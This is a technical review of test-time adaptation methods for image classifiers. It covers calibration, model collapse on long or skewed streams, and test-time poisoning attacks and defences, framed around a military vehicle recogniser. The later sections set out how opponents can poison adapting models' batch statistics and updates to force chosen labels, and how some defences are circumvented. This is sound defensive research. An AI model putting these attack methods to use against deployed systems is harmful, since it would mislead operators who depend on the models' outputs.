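| Test | Source model | Tent | MM-TTA | AdaPGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50-C, damaged video | 59.9% | 59.4% | 54.5% | 66.1% |
| Kinetics50-C, damaged sound | 69.3% | 69.6% | 69.4% | 73.2% |
| VGGSound-C, damaged video | 56.0% | 55.8% | 32.0% | 57.0% |
| VGGSound-C, damaged sound | 25.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% | 36.8% |

Xu and colleagues propose AdaPGC, which keeps a running estimate of how each class's features are distributed and adds that evidence to the logits. It also estimates which input is damaged by comparing the prediction from each input alone with the combined prediction. It then pulls the features of the input whose prediction differs more towards those of the other. This assumes that the combined prediction still mostly follows the healthy input. If the damaged input dominated, the method would misidentify the healthy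 one as damaged.

The VGGSound-C model seems to depend heavily on sound, since corrupted sound hurts it far more than corrupted video. Tent had almost no effect in three of the four tests, but it destroyed the model's performance in the one where the more important input had failed. MM-TTA, a 2022 method designed to segment 3D scenes, also did badly on VGGSound-C, so success with one combination of sensors may not transfer to another.

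"Calibration" in the title refers to adjusting the predictions. Xu and colleagues report accuracy but not ECE or average confidence. Tent's answers were useless in that test, with an accuracy of 4.5%, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a hand-off threshold would have caught them.

### Detection, lidar, radar and infrared

Unlike a classifier, an object detector discards predictions that score below a cut-off, so calibration describes only the boxes that remain. Suppose a change in image statistics lowers the scores of 50 of the 1,000 real vehicles in a scene, and all 50 fall below the cut-off. The system can't hand them over to a person because it has already discarded them, and ECE on the remaining boxes might even improve. A test of an adapted detector would therefore need to count missed objects as well as measure calibration.

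Entropy minimisation should still raise confidence on lidar, synthetic-aperture radar (which builds images from radar echoes) and infrared data. But the size and even the sign of the resulting calibration error depend on the network and how confident it was before adaptation, as the results for EfficientNet-B0 and Caltech101 show. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested radar or infrared images.

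The closest evidence for overhead sensors comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images labelled by land use. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, TPS raised zero-shot CLIP's accuracy from 42.0% to 44.6% and its ECE from 7.2% to 49.0%. If the adapted model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 94%, so most of its errors would have passed a confidence threshold of 0.85. ZAEC lowered the ECE to 16.2%, still more than twice the unadapted model's.

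## What happens when adaptation runs for a long time or the stream is skewed?

Entropy minimisation can end in collapse, where the adapted model assigns almost every input to one or a few classes with high confidence. Long streams, streams sorted by class, and severe or mixed corruption make collapse more likely. Resetting the model to its source weights at fixed intervals works about as well as most of the more elaborate safeguards. Nearly all the evidence concerns accuracy, but a few calibration measurements suggest that a model can avoid collapse and still be worse calibrated than the source model.

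### Why collapse satisfies the objective

A recogniser that labels every vehicle "truck" with certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, whatever the images contain. In *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Han, Na and Hwang (2025) point out that the entropy gradient vanishes both when all classes are equally likely and when one class has all the probability. Entropy is at its maximum in the first case, so gradient descent moves the model away from it. The second case is a minimum, and a model that reaches it has no gradient to move it out.

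The change can be abrupt. Han and colleagues used pseudo-labelling to adapt a vision transformer to the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, without resets. Its error stayed between 40% and 54% for the first nine corruptions, jumped to 93.8% on fog, the tenth, and was above 98% on the remaining five. Those five included brightness, the easiest corruption, on which the source model's error was 26.4%.

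An unbalanced mix of classes can start the slide. Suppose the vehicle recogniser uses layer normalisation, so the mix of vehicles doesn't affect the normalised values, which are +1 for trucks and −1 for cars. The truck logit minus the car logit is $2.9\hat{x} + \beta$, and entropy minimisation trains only the shift $\beta$, which starts at 0. Each truck raises $\beta$ by 0.14 and each car lowers it by 0.14, so equal numbers cancel out.

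If most of the vehicles are trucks, $\beta$ rises, and the model becomes more confident about trucks and less confident about cars. Each truck then pushes $\beta$ up less, while each car pushes it down harder, with a push of at most 0.22. The cars can stop the rise only if trucks make up less than about 85% of the stream. Above that share, $\beta$ eventually passes 2.9 and the model labels the cars as trucks. From then on, the cars push $\beta$ up too.

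The threshold depends on the model's initial confidence. If the recogniser starts at 0.73 confidence on every vehicle, as it might in heavy fog, any majority of trucks is enough to cause collapse, because the update from each car shrinks as confidence on cars falls further. Tent also trains the scales, which can raise confidence on both classes, so a real network should tolerate more imbalance than this calculation suggests. The calculation still fits Chen and colleagues' finding that collapse is more severe in networks with low source accuracy.

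### Rewarding a varied mix of predictions

A common safeguard adds a term that depends on the whole batch. If $p_i$ is the prediction for image $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction over a batch of $n$ images, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) - \lambda H(\bar{p})$$

The first term is small when each prediction is certain. The second lowers the loss when the predictions across the batch cover many classes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. On a balanced batch of trucks and cars, a model that confidently labels every vehicle "truck" has a loss of zero, while a model that confidently labels every vehicle correctly has a loss of $-0.69\lambda$, so collapse no longer minimizes the loss.

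This works only if the batch is varied. For a convoy of ten trucks, ten correct and certain predictions have a loss of zero, but labelling five of the trucks as cars lowers it to $-0.69\lambda$. The term therefore trains the model to make mistakes, much as batch statistics cause errors when one class dominates the batch. With a batch of one, $\bar{p}$ is the prediction itself, so at $\lambda = 1$ the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues similarly object that methods that keep features varied within a batch assume large, shuffled batches.

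EATA compares each prediction with a running average of earlier ones and skips images whose predictions are too similar to that average. This doesn't require a balanced batch, but in a convoy EATA would learn from few of the trucks.

### The CCC benchmark and periodic resets

Maharana and colleagues name two main risks of adapting without resets. Error accumulation occurs when mistakes on early images distort the updates that later predictions depend on. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when the model loses what it learned in its original training. A short test may end before either is noticeable.

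*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a longer benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the standard ImageNet-C sequence and equivalent to nearly three days of video at 30 frames per second. Each image has two corruptions, and over successive images one fades as the other grows. The mixture keeps the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 roughly constant throughout a run, at about 34%, 17% or 2% depending on the difficulty level. The 27 runs cover every combination of three difficulty levels, three speeds of change and three orderings.

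The paper's own method, RDumb, is deliberately simple. It uses ETA (EATA without the penalty on weight changes) and restores the source weights every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. The table shows average accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Standard sequence | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| BN adaptation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
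| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| SLR | 12.4% | 22.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues use "collapse" for any fall in accuracy below the source model's, not only for predicting a single class. By this definition, Tent, SLR and CoTTA collapsed at all three difficulty levels of CCC, even though SLR rewards varied predictions. ETA did better than EATA on the standard sequence but was almost always wrong on the medium and hard versions of CCC. BN adaptation involves no training, so it cannot accumulate errors from it, and it beat the source model at every level.

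EATA was the only published method that trains the network and stayed more accurate than the source model throughout, but this result depended on the architecture. With a vision transformer on medium CCC, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the source model and 50.2% for RDumb. Strengthening the penalty on weight changes made EATA perform worse. The comparison may slightly disadvantage EATA, because Press and colleagues estimated which weights to protect from the corrupted stream, while EATA's official code uses clean images.

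RDumb works because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On corruptions that Press and colleagues kept out of the main test, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, so a reset model soon recovers. The exact interval matters little unless resets are very frequent. On the same corruptions, accuracy was 46.7% when the model was reset every 1,000 updates, 46.4% at every 2,000 and 42.1% at every 125.

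RDumb's lead over EATA on the easy and hard versions of CCC is about the size of the variation between runs. RDumb can also do worse than no adaptation. On hard CCC, one transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation. The results show that a fixed reset is difficult to beat, but it doesn't always help.

### Why accuracy rises before it falls

Press and colleagues reproduced collapse in a model small enough to analyse, with two input features, a batch-normalisation layer and a logistic regression. The model separates two classes, each a Gaussian cloud. They rotated the data slightly, added noise mainly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, and used Tent to train the two batch-normalisation scales for 60,000 steps.

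With a noise variance of 4, accuracy rose and levelled off. With a variance of 25, it rose at first and then fell while entropy kept dropping. The two classes are only 2 units apart in the original data, so the wider noise spreads the points much further than the class difference does. A boundary that splits the noise can therefore give more confident answers than one that splits the classes, and Tent reached the accurate solution first but then moved on to the more confident one.

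The small model also predicts that the trained scales keep growing. Press and colleagues found this growth in every layer of a ResNet-50 that ran on medium CCC without resets, but it became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. Weight size would therefore be a poor early warning of collapse.

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues studied the features of a larger network, a ResNet-50. They ran Tent on it for 50,000 updates on each of many corrupted datasets, divided the features of the test images into 16 clusters, matched each cluster to the average feature of one training class, and measured the average distance between the matched pairs.

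In the first phase, the clusters tighten near the training classes and accuracy improves. In the second phase, the clusters usually keep tightening but drift away from the training classes, and accuracy falls. The correlation between the change in distance and the change in accuracy was −0.79 in this phase. The turning point depends on the data, so no single number of updates is safe for every stream.

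Tighter clusters are therefore not evidence that the model is still improving. If a cluster drifts across a decision boundary, the model could assign many images to the same wrong class with little change in confidence. The correlation doesn't prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy, and the analysis covers only 16 broad classes, about a fifth of the images. Measuring the distance requires the training data, which a deployed system usually doesn't have.

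### Sorted and mixed streams

The order of the images can cause problems even in networks without batch statistics. The 2023 paper that introduced SAR proposed three difficult streams, which later papers have adopted: images sorted by class, images with all 15 corruptions mixed together, and images that arrive one at a time. Chen and colleagues tested these streams on five networks with group or layer normalisation. The table gives accuracy at severity 5, averaged over the networks.

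| Method | Shuffled, one corruption at a time | Sorted by class | 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 33.5% | 30.9% | 14.3% |
| SAR | 38.0% | 38.8% | 39.5% |
| EATA | 47.5% | 40.7% | 42.9% |

EATA lost 6.8 points and Tent lost 2.6 when the same images were sorted by class. On the mixed stream, Tent did worse than the source model on all five networks. That stream contains 750,000 images, so its length may have contributed to the failure in addition to the mixture.

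Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some corruptions collapses. In Han and colleagues' results for a vision transformer on the sorted stream, Tent raised average accuracy from 29.9% to 52.9% but lowered accuracy from 15.8% to 3.5% on snow and from 26.3% to 7.8% on frost. Snow and frost were also the two corruptions on which Tent failed when images arrived one at a time. Tent's effect also depended on severity. On mixed corruptions, it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% at severity 3 but lowered it from 29.9% to 24.1% at severity 5.

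SAR tries to address these failures by filtering out images that produce large gradients and steering the network towards weights where small changes barely affect the entropy. It avoided most of Tent's losses but scored only 8.6% on snow in the sorted stream. Chen and colleagues argue that filtering is only a partial solution, because thresholds that suit one kind of image may not suit another, and training on the remaining images can still make the model collapse.

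### Changing the objective

Han and colleagues' ranked entropy minimisation (REM) is based on the idea that hiding part of an object should make a model less certain. A vision transformer's attention scores indicate which parts of an image it relies on most. REM uses these scores to make two copies of each image, one with the top 5% hidden and one with the top 10% hidden. One loss pulls the predictions for more heavily masked versions towards those for less masked ones. A second loss penalises the model when it is more certain about a masked copy than about a less masked version. Like Tent, REM trains only the normalisation layers.

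On the standard sequence of 15 corruptions, the vision transformer's error was 55.8% without adaptation, 51.0% with Tent and 39.2% with REM. REM was also more accurate than SAR on the sorted, mixed and one-at-a-time streams, but it took about twice as long to run as Tent. Han and colleagues acknowledge that REM lacks a rigorous proof and that real images are diverse enough to include counterexamples to its masking assumption.

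ZeroSiam, proposed by Chen and colleagues, compares two predictions for the same image. It inserts a small linear layer, the predictor, in front of the classifier. One prediction, $p^o$, passes through the predictor, and the other, $p^r$, skips it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r)$$

where $D$ measures how far the two predictions differ, and no gradient flows through $p^r$. The predictor starts as the identity, so the two predictions agree at first. Easy ways to lower entropy, such as enlarging the logits or favouring one class, tend to show up in the predictor first. The predictions then diverge, and $D$ pushes back.

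ZeroSiam averaged 52.9% on the sorted stream, 12 points more than EATA. Its lead was smaller on the shuffled stream (50.1% against 47.5%) and the mixed one (44.2% against 42.9%). It took no longer than Tent to process 50,000 images. A variant with a randomly initialised predictor also restored models that had already collapsed under Tent, but only on four of seven corruptions.

Chen and colleagues say their design rules out collapsed solutions, but the formula doesn't support so strong a claim. If both predictions give the same class with certainty, the entropy and the difference between the predictions are zero, so the total loss is zero. Their proof that entropy stays above zero assumes that $p^r$ has not collapsed, which is part of what it needs to show. REM has the same gap, because a model that gives one class with certainty to every version of an image satisfies both REM losses. Both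 methods seem to make collapse harder to reach without removing it as a solution. Their test results are encouraging, but the test streams are much shorter than a CCC run.

### Resetting when predictions change

A fixed reset can come too early, discarding useful adaptation, or too late. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, replaces the timer with a drift detector. The method keeps a running average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the entropy $H$ of recent predictions, and resets the model when

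$$\frac{|H - \mu|}{\sigma} > 2.5$$

Another version applies the same test to the difference between the current class probabilities and a reference distribution. Each version can restore the source weights completely or move the current weights part of the way back toward them.

Mishra tested a ResNet-50 on nine medium CCC streams of one million images each. RDumb averaged 41.6% accuracy. Full resets reached 44.2% with the entropy detector and 43.8% with the other detector, while partial resets scored about the same as RDumb. The entropy detector helped most on the fastest-changing streams, where it raised accuracy from 37.4% to 43.1%, and added only half a percentage point on the slowest.

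These results need independent confirmation. The threshold of 2.5 was the best of three values on medium CCC itself, whereas Press and colleagues chose RDumb's interval on separate corruptions. The paper reports an improvement of 2–3 points in one place and 3–5 in another, and its results support the lower range.

The detector could also miss a gradual collapse, because if entropy falls slowly, the running average falls with it and no single value looks unusual. Mishra warns that entropy may be an unreliable signal when classes are heavily imbalanced. A recogniser following a convoy would face that imbalance, and a reliable signal would matter most then.

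### Confidence before and after collapse

Han and colleagues measured calibration as well as accuracy on ImageNet-C. ViDA, one of the methods they compared, adds small trainable modules to the network.

| Method | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.8% | 5.3% |
| Tent | 51.0% | 12.6% |
| SAR | 45.2% | 10.3% |
| ViDA | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| REM | 39.2% | 8.7% |

REM had the lowest error and the lowest ECE of the adapted models but was still worse calibrated than the source model, so preventing collapse didn't prevent miscalibration. Lower error didn't always mean better calibration, since ViDA had the second-lowest error but the highest ECE. These figures cover a single sequence of corruptions and don't show how calibration changes over days of use.

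The other long-stream results give less direct evidence about calibration. The RDumb paper uses "calibration" to mean matching the difficulty of the corruptions, and it compares methods by accuracy, as Mishra does. Chen and colleagues found that logits keep growing under Tent but level off under ZeroSiam. This should limit overconfidence, but stable logits can still be too large for the model's accuracy.

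Stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable calibration. On CIFAR-10-C, Press and colleagues found that Tent had not collapsed after 100 million images. In the separate test described earlier, Tent's calibration error on noisy CIFAR-10-C images tripled in a far shorter run. The two experiments used different streams, so they don't show how large the error would become over 100 million images.

After a full collapse, a hand-off threshold gives no protection, because the model is confident about everything. A skewed stream can also hide the collapse. Suppose 95% of the vehicles in a convoy are trucks, and a collapsed recogniser labels every vehicle "truck" at a confidence of 0.99, so its accuracy is 95% and its ECE is only 0.04. When the convoy ends and civilian cars arrive, the recogniser labels them all as trucks, still at 0.99, and passes none of them to a person.

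The best reset interval for accuracy may also be too long for calibration. RDumb resets every 1,000 updates, but the earlier ImageNet-C results suggest that Tent's ECE rises with the number of updates even within the first 800. In Press and colleagues' test, resetting every 250 updates lowered RDumb's accuracy by only 2.3 points. RDumb uses a different loss from Tent, so the calibration benefit is uncertain, but more frequent resets could be worthwhile for a system that uses confidence to decide which cases a person sees.

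## What can an opponent do by supplying inputs to an adapting model?

An opponent who controls some of an adapting model's inputs can make it misclassify inputs the opponent never touched. In the strongest published attack, altering 5% of the images in a batch made the model assign another image a label the opponent chose more than 90% of the time. Opponents with less access do little damage to methods that update slowly, but they can still severely degrade Tent. The published tests mostly measure error rates, so they don't show whether a hand-off threshold would catch the damaged predictions.

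### How one input changes the prediction for another

In test-time poisoning, an opponent supplies unlabelled inputs to an adapting model already in use, which affects how the model classifies other inputs. Poisoning the training data also affects other inputs, but the opponent has to get material into the training set before deployment. A frozen model classifies each input on its own, so an opponent who alters an image to make the model misclassify it (an adversarial example) affects only that image.

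An opponent's inputs immediately change the batch statistics, which can change the model's predictions for other inputs in the same batch. Suppose the vehicle recogniser from the fog example receives a batch of four trucks, four cars and two inputs from an opponent. The trucks have an activation of 7, the cars 3 and the opponent's inputs 20. The batch mean is 8 and the standard deviation about 6.3, so trucks normalise to −0.16 and cars to −0.80. The model labels all eight vehicles "car", with a confidence of 0.61 for the trucks and 0.91 for the cars. Without the opponent's inputs, it would label all eight correctly with a confidence of 0.95.

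Parameter updates let an opponent's images affect later batches. Tent computes its gradient from every image in the batch, so the opponent's images help to set the scales and shifts used to classify the next one. This can happen without batch normalisation. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) attacked test-time training (TTT), which keeps training the network on an auxiliary task such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Their TTT networks used group normalisation, which normalises each image separately. After 100 poisoned images, accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images still fell by 36.9 points, to 27.0%.

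Cong and colleagues point out that this kind of poisoning is in some ways harder than poisoning a training set, because the model sees each poisoned image only once, most methods update only a few parameters, and updates from ordinary inputs counteract the attack.

A method that adapts to one image and then resets blocks both attack routes. For this reason, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exclude single-image methods from their tests in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. MEMO works this way, but it was badly calibrated in Tan and colleagues' tests.

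### Three threat models

Wu and colleagues assume the most powerful attacker, perhaps an insider, who can read the model's current weights and every other image in the batch. Cong and colleagues' attacker never sees the target model's weights or outputs and prepares the images on a substitute model. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) object that attacks like these rest on unrealistic assumptions. Their attacker has the source model but sees the probabilities the system returns only for the attacker's own inputs.

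| | Wu and colleagues | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | current weights | none, but has data similar to the training set | source weights and architecture |
| Knowledge of the adaptation method | not needed in most tests | needed | not needed, but the best attack varies by method |
| Other inputs in the batch | can read them | cannot see them | cannot see them |
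| Labels | other inputs' true labels, if the aim is general damage | none from the target's users | those of the attacker's own images |
| Share of inputs controlled | mostly 2.5–20% of a batch of 200 | from ten images up to the whole stream | half the stream |
| Methods tested | BN adaptation, Tent, four kinds of pseudo-labelling | TTT, DUA, Tent, RPL | Tent, RPL, EATA, TTAC, SAR, CoTTA, ROID |
| Example of harm from attacking Tent | ImageNet-C error 45.5% → 75.0%, with 10% of the batch | accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images down 12.5 points, after 40 poisoned batches | CIFAR-10-C error 19.7% → 73.9% |

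DUA updates a running average of the BN statistics one image at a time. RPL is similar to Tent but uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, and TTAC aligns the features of test images with those of the training data.

In tests at corruption severity 3, Wu and colleagues altered ten images in a batch of 200 and made the model assign their chosen label to an ImageNet-C image in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. With twenty altered images, they always succeeded. The attack was less effective on CIFAR-10-C, where 40 altered images succeeded in 83% to 93% of trials. BN adaptation alone was the most vulnerable, but the parameter updates of the other methods gave little protection.

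Two variations would make such an attack hard to notice. When Wu and colleagues limited themselves to almost invisible changes, altering 32 images out of 200 still gave a success rate near 100% on ImageNet-C. They also tried to make the model misclassify one CIFAR-10-C image without affecting the rest of the batch. This worked more than 75% of the time, and accuracy on the other images fell by only about two percentage points.

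Without access to the batch, the attack on Tent is much less efficient. Cong and colleagues used 40 poisoned batches containing 8,000 images. When each batch had a 20% chance of being poisoned, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on clean images and 11.6 on low-contrast ones. The model normalised the test images with their own statistics, so these losses come only from the parameter updates.

DUA was far more fragile. Ten poisoned images cut its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%, and the attack didn't need a substitute model. But DUA recovered when 500 ordinary images followed 500 poisoned ones. Its accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images ended at 66.2%, above the frozen model's 58.1%. In the reverse order it ended at 44.4%, so the most recent inputs matter most.

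### What remained under tighter assumptions

Su and colleagues reran the two earlier attacks under their own rules, spacing poisoned batches evenly among batches of untouched images. The average error across seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C was 18.3% without an attack, 20.1% with Wu and colleagues' attack and 21.7% with Cong and colleagues'. These rules put Wu and colleagues' attack at a disadvantage, because it was designed for an opponent who can see and exploit other images in the same batch.

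They then developed stronger attacks for these rules. The table gives the error on untouched images without an attack and under whichever tested attack did the most harm, again with evenly spaced poisoned batches.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.8% | 46.2% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% → 73.9% | 60.3% → 92.1% | 63.5% → 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% → 45.2% | 32.2% → 47.3% | – |
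| SAR | 18.9% → 26.8% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% → 18.3% | 32.1% → 32.8% | 63.0% → 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% → 19.1% | 29.1% → 32.3% | 53.4% → 59.9% |

On ImageNet-C, every adapted model under attack still made fewer errors than the source model, so an operator would lose accuracy by switching adaptation off. On the CIFAR sets, whether to switch it off depends on the method, because the attacks left Tent and EATA worse than no adaptation, while CoTTA and ROID lost at most about three points. Concentrating the poisoned batches in a short period usually did more harm. It raised EATA's error on CIFAR-10-C to 51.0%, and CoTTA and ROID lost up to about five points on the CIFAR sets.

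Tent was already failing on CIFAR-100-C without an attack, with an error of 60.3%. One of the older attacks in the comparison reduced that error to 33.9%, perhaps because the poisoned images interrupted the model's collapse.

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. That holds for CoTTA and ROID, but their test is stricter than in earlier work only in limiting what the attacker knows. Their attacker controls half the stream, compared with a tenth of the batch in Wu and colleagues' main ImageNet-C test, and may change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which is easily visible.

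Hiding the current weights gave little protection. Su and colleagues built a copy of the model from the system's answers to their own inputs, and it was about as useful for attacks as the real weights. Tent's error was 73.9% with the copy and 73.6% with the real weights. Hiding the answers helped more. With only the source model, their best attack on CIFAR-10-C raised the error to 63.0% for Tent, 23.8% for EATA and 21.9% for SAR.

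### An opponent in front of the sensor

All three studies alter digital images pixel by pixel. An opponent who can only place objects in view of a vehicle's camera, or shine a light at it, has different capabilities.

Several of the assumptions fail for such an opponent, who can't see the other images in the batch or the probabilities a fielded recogniser produces. The opponent could get the current weights only from a captured system that was still adapting. The opponent also can't control individual pixels, because distance, viewing angle and lighting change how an object appears. Wu and colleagues' tests with artificial snow and fog come a little closer to natural conditions. With 20 altered images out of 200, the attack on Tent succeeded 68% of the time with snow and 76% with fog, but these were still digital effects computed with full knowledge of the model.

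Other assumptions remain plausible. The adaptation method may well be public, and if the recogniser is built on a downloaded network, the opponent can get its approximate source weights. The opponent doesn't need to control the order of the inputs, since Cong and colleagues' attacks worked without it. The opponent could also plausibly supply a large share of the stream. At 30 frames per second, a batch of 200 covers less than seven seconds, so one object that stays in view for ten seconds could fill it.

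Light or radio interference that affects every frame leaves no untouched inputs to damage, and it acts like a sudden change of weather. With plain BN adaptation, the effect ends with the last affected batch, but Tent's parameter changes remain after the interference stops.

The most practical attack probably needs no specially made images. An opponent who influences which vehicles a camera sees can skew the mix of classes, and Gong and colleagues showed with correlated streams that a skewed mix can be enough to make BN adaptation fail. The opponent needs no knowledge of the model, and defences that look for malicious images would miss the attack because every image is genuine.

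### Replacing the mean with the median

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) changes the BN layer itself. It subtracts the batch median from each activation instead of the mean. It still divides by a standard deviation, but measures it around the median.

Suppose a channel has activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an opponent who controls the last one changes it to 50.

| | Centre | Standard deviation | The other four after normalising |
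|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 1.4 | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 |
| Attack, ordinary BN | 12 | 19.0 | −0.58, −0.53, −0.47, −0.42 |
| Attack, MedBN | 3 | 21.0 | −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05 |

Ordinary BN puts all four untouched values on the same side of zero. MedBN keeps them centred, but the inflated standard deviation squeezes them together. Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move a mean by any amount, whereas the median stays within the range of the untouched values as long as the opponent controls fewer than half of the values. The proof doesn't cover the standard deviation, which an opponent can still distort because it is computed from an average.

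They also tried replacing the standard deviation with the median distance from the centre, which in this example is 1 both before and after the attack. This gave a strong defence but substantially reduced performance, so they kept the average.

In their main tests, the attacker has full access to the model and the batch, like Wu and colleagues' attacker, and also knows about the defence. The table compares BN adaptation with ordinary BN and with MedBN at severity 5. The attacker controls 20% of the batch on the CIFAR sets and 10% on ImageNet-C.

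| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in forcing a chosen label | 83.9% → 19.2% | 91.8% → 2.8% | 97.8% → 0.4% |
| Error under an attack on the whole batch | 31.0% → 22.3% | 59.8% → 48.6% | 81.5% → 69.7% |
| Error without an attack | 14.9% → 15.2% | 40.1% → 40.8% | 66.6% → 69.6% |

MedBN lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 2.9 points when there is no attack. On ImageNet-C it adds 2.9 points of error to an ordinary batch and removes 11.7 from an attacked one, so it reduces average error if the opponent attacks more than about a fifth of batches. On CIFAR-10-C the threshold is about 3%.

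MedBN also helped in segmenting street scenes. One malicious image in a batch of three changed the label of a chosen pixel in another image 69.2% of the time with ordinary BN and never with MedBN. Without an attack, mIoU was 25.4% with ordinary BN and 24.2% with MedBN.

MedBN's protection weakens as the attacker controls more of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, an attacker who controlled 80 of 200 images forced the chosen label in 38.3% of trials against MedBN, compared with 99.5% against ordinary BN. Damage also accumulates when the opponent poisons every batch. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, such an attack on the whole batch gave an error of 35.7% with ordinary BN and 25.8% with MedBN.

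Park and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, meaning one redesigned to get around a particular defence. It kept the median of the malicious values close to the median of the untouched ones. Against Tent with MedBN, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary attack. The lower rate is weak evidence for the defence, because an attacker who knows both attacks would use the ordinary one. The adaptive attack also concentrated on the median, although the standard deviation looks easier to manipulate. The 18.4% is therefore best read as a minimum success rate for a capable attacker.

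### Filters, slower updates and sturdier source models

EATA and similar methods already skip high-entropy images, which include some poisoned ones. Su and colleagues tested this filter on CIFAR-10-C against two of their attacks, one using images that leave the model uncertain and the other using images that it gets wrong with high confidence. They then added other safeguards one at a time. The table shows the error on untouched images, which is 19.7% for Tent without an attack.

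| Safeguards | Uncertain poisoned images | Confidently wrong poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None (entropy minimisation only) | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Entropy filter | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Filter and altered copies of each image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Filter, altered copies and slowly averaged weights | 19.8% | 20.2% |

The filter alone removes more than half of the error caused by uncertain images but does little against confident ones, which amount to an adaptive attack on it. Park and colleagues found the same weakness. The malicious images in their tests tended to have low entropy, and when 20% of a batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filters were malicious too. A filter like EATA's also acts only on the training step, after the rejected images have already entered the batch's mean and variance.

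Altered copies help because the model has to give consistent answers across them, and averaged weights help because no single batch can move them far. Neither seems to reduce accuracy, since CoTTA uses both and made fewer errors than Tent on CIFAR-10-C without an attack (16.5% against 19.7%). The extra copies take more computing time. Su and colleagues did not design an attack around the full combination, so its near-perfect result may not hold against one. CoTTA's resistance to poisoning also doesn't show that it is well calibrated, and its ECE on ImageNet-C is high.

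Slower updates can protect the batch statistics as well. Park and colleagues tested a running average that starts from the training values and gives 80% of the weight to earlier statistics. With ordinary BN, it reduced the attacker's success rate at forcing a label from 83.9% to 18.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 97.8% to 11.0% on ImageNet-C. They warn that weighting old statistics heavily can hurt accuracy under new conditions.

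Wu and colleagues mixed training statistics into each batch's statistics at a fixed weight of 0.6, and used only training statistics in the last few BN layers, where they found the attack had the most effect. On ImageNet-C, this lowered the attacker's success by about 50% with a negligible loss of accuracy, but attacks with more malicious images could still succeed.

Cleaning the images before they reached the model was the least successful defence. Cong and colleagues tried JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, and random resizing with padding, but TTT's accuracy kept falling as poisoned images arrived.

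Adversarial training, which includes deliberately misleading images in the original training, did better. In Cong and colleagues' test, it stopped the damage but lowered the model's accuracy and made each training epoch about 13 times longer. Wu and colleagues found that it cut the attacker's success on ImageNet-C by about 80% when eight images in a batch of 200 were malicious. With 32 malicious images, the attacker again succeeded more than 70% of the time.

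These four studies date from 2023 and 2024, and later attacks may do more harm than they measured.

### Would a hand-off threshold catch the damage?

All four studies mainly report error rates, accuracies and attack success rates, and none gives the confidence of the damaged predictions. Su and colleagues plot entropy for their poisoned images. Park and colleagues plot it for both untouched and malicious images, but do not separate out the predictions that the attack damaged.

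In Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, an attacker who controlled 20% of the batch raised Tent's error from 10.5% to 27.0%, or 165 extra errors per 1,000 predictions. If these errors have low confidence, a person has 165 more cases to review, but if they have high confidence, none of them are reviewed.

A single BN channel gives some reason for optimism. If the opponent controls a share $s$ of the values in a batch, the average of the untouched values after normalisation can't move further from zero than

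$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

because an extreme input also inflates the standard deviation. At $s = 0.2$ the limit is 0.5. In the vehicle recogniser, a truck always has a higher activation than the average untouched vehicle, so a truck that the attack turns into a "car" lies at most 0.5 below zero. The logit gap is then at most 1.45 and the confidence at most 0.81. A threshold of 0.85 would send every such error to a person. The opponent would need about 26% of the batch to push an error past it.

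A real network has thousands of channels across many layers, and small shifts that all favour the same wrong class add up. With 5% of the batch, the limit for one channel is only 0.23, yet Wu and colleagues could force almost any label they chose on ImageNet-C. The single-channel limit is therefore a poor guide to how confident a deep network's errors will be.

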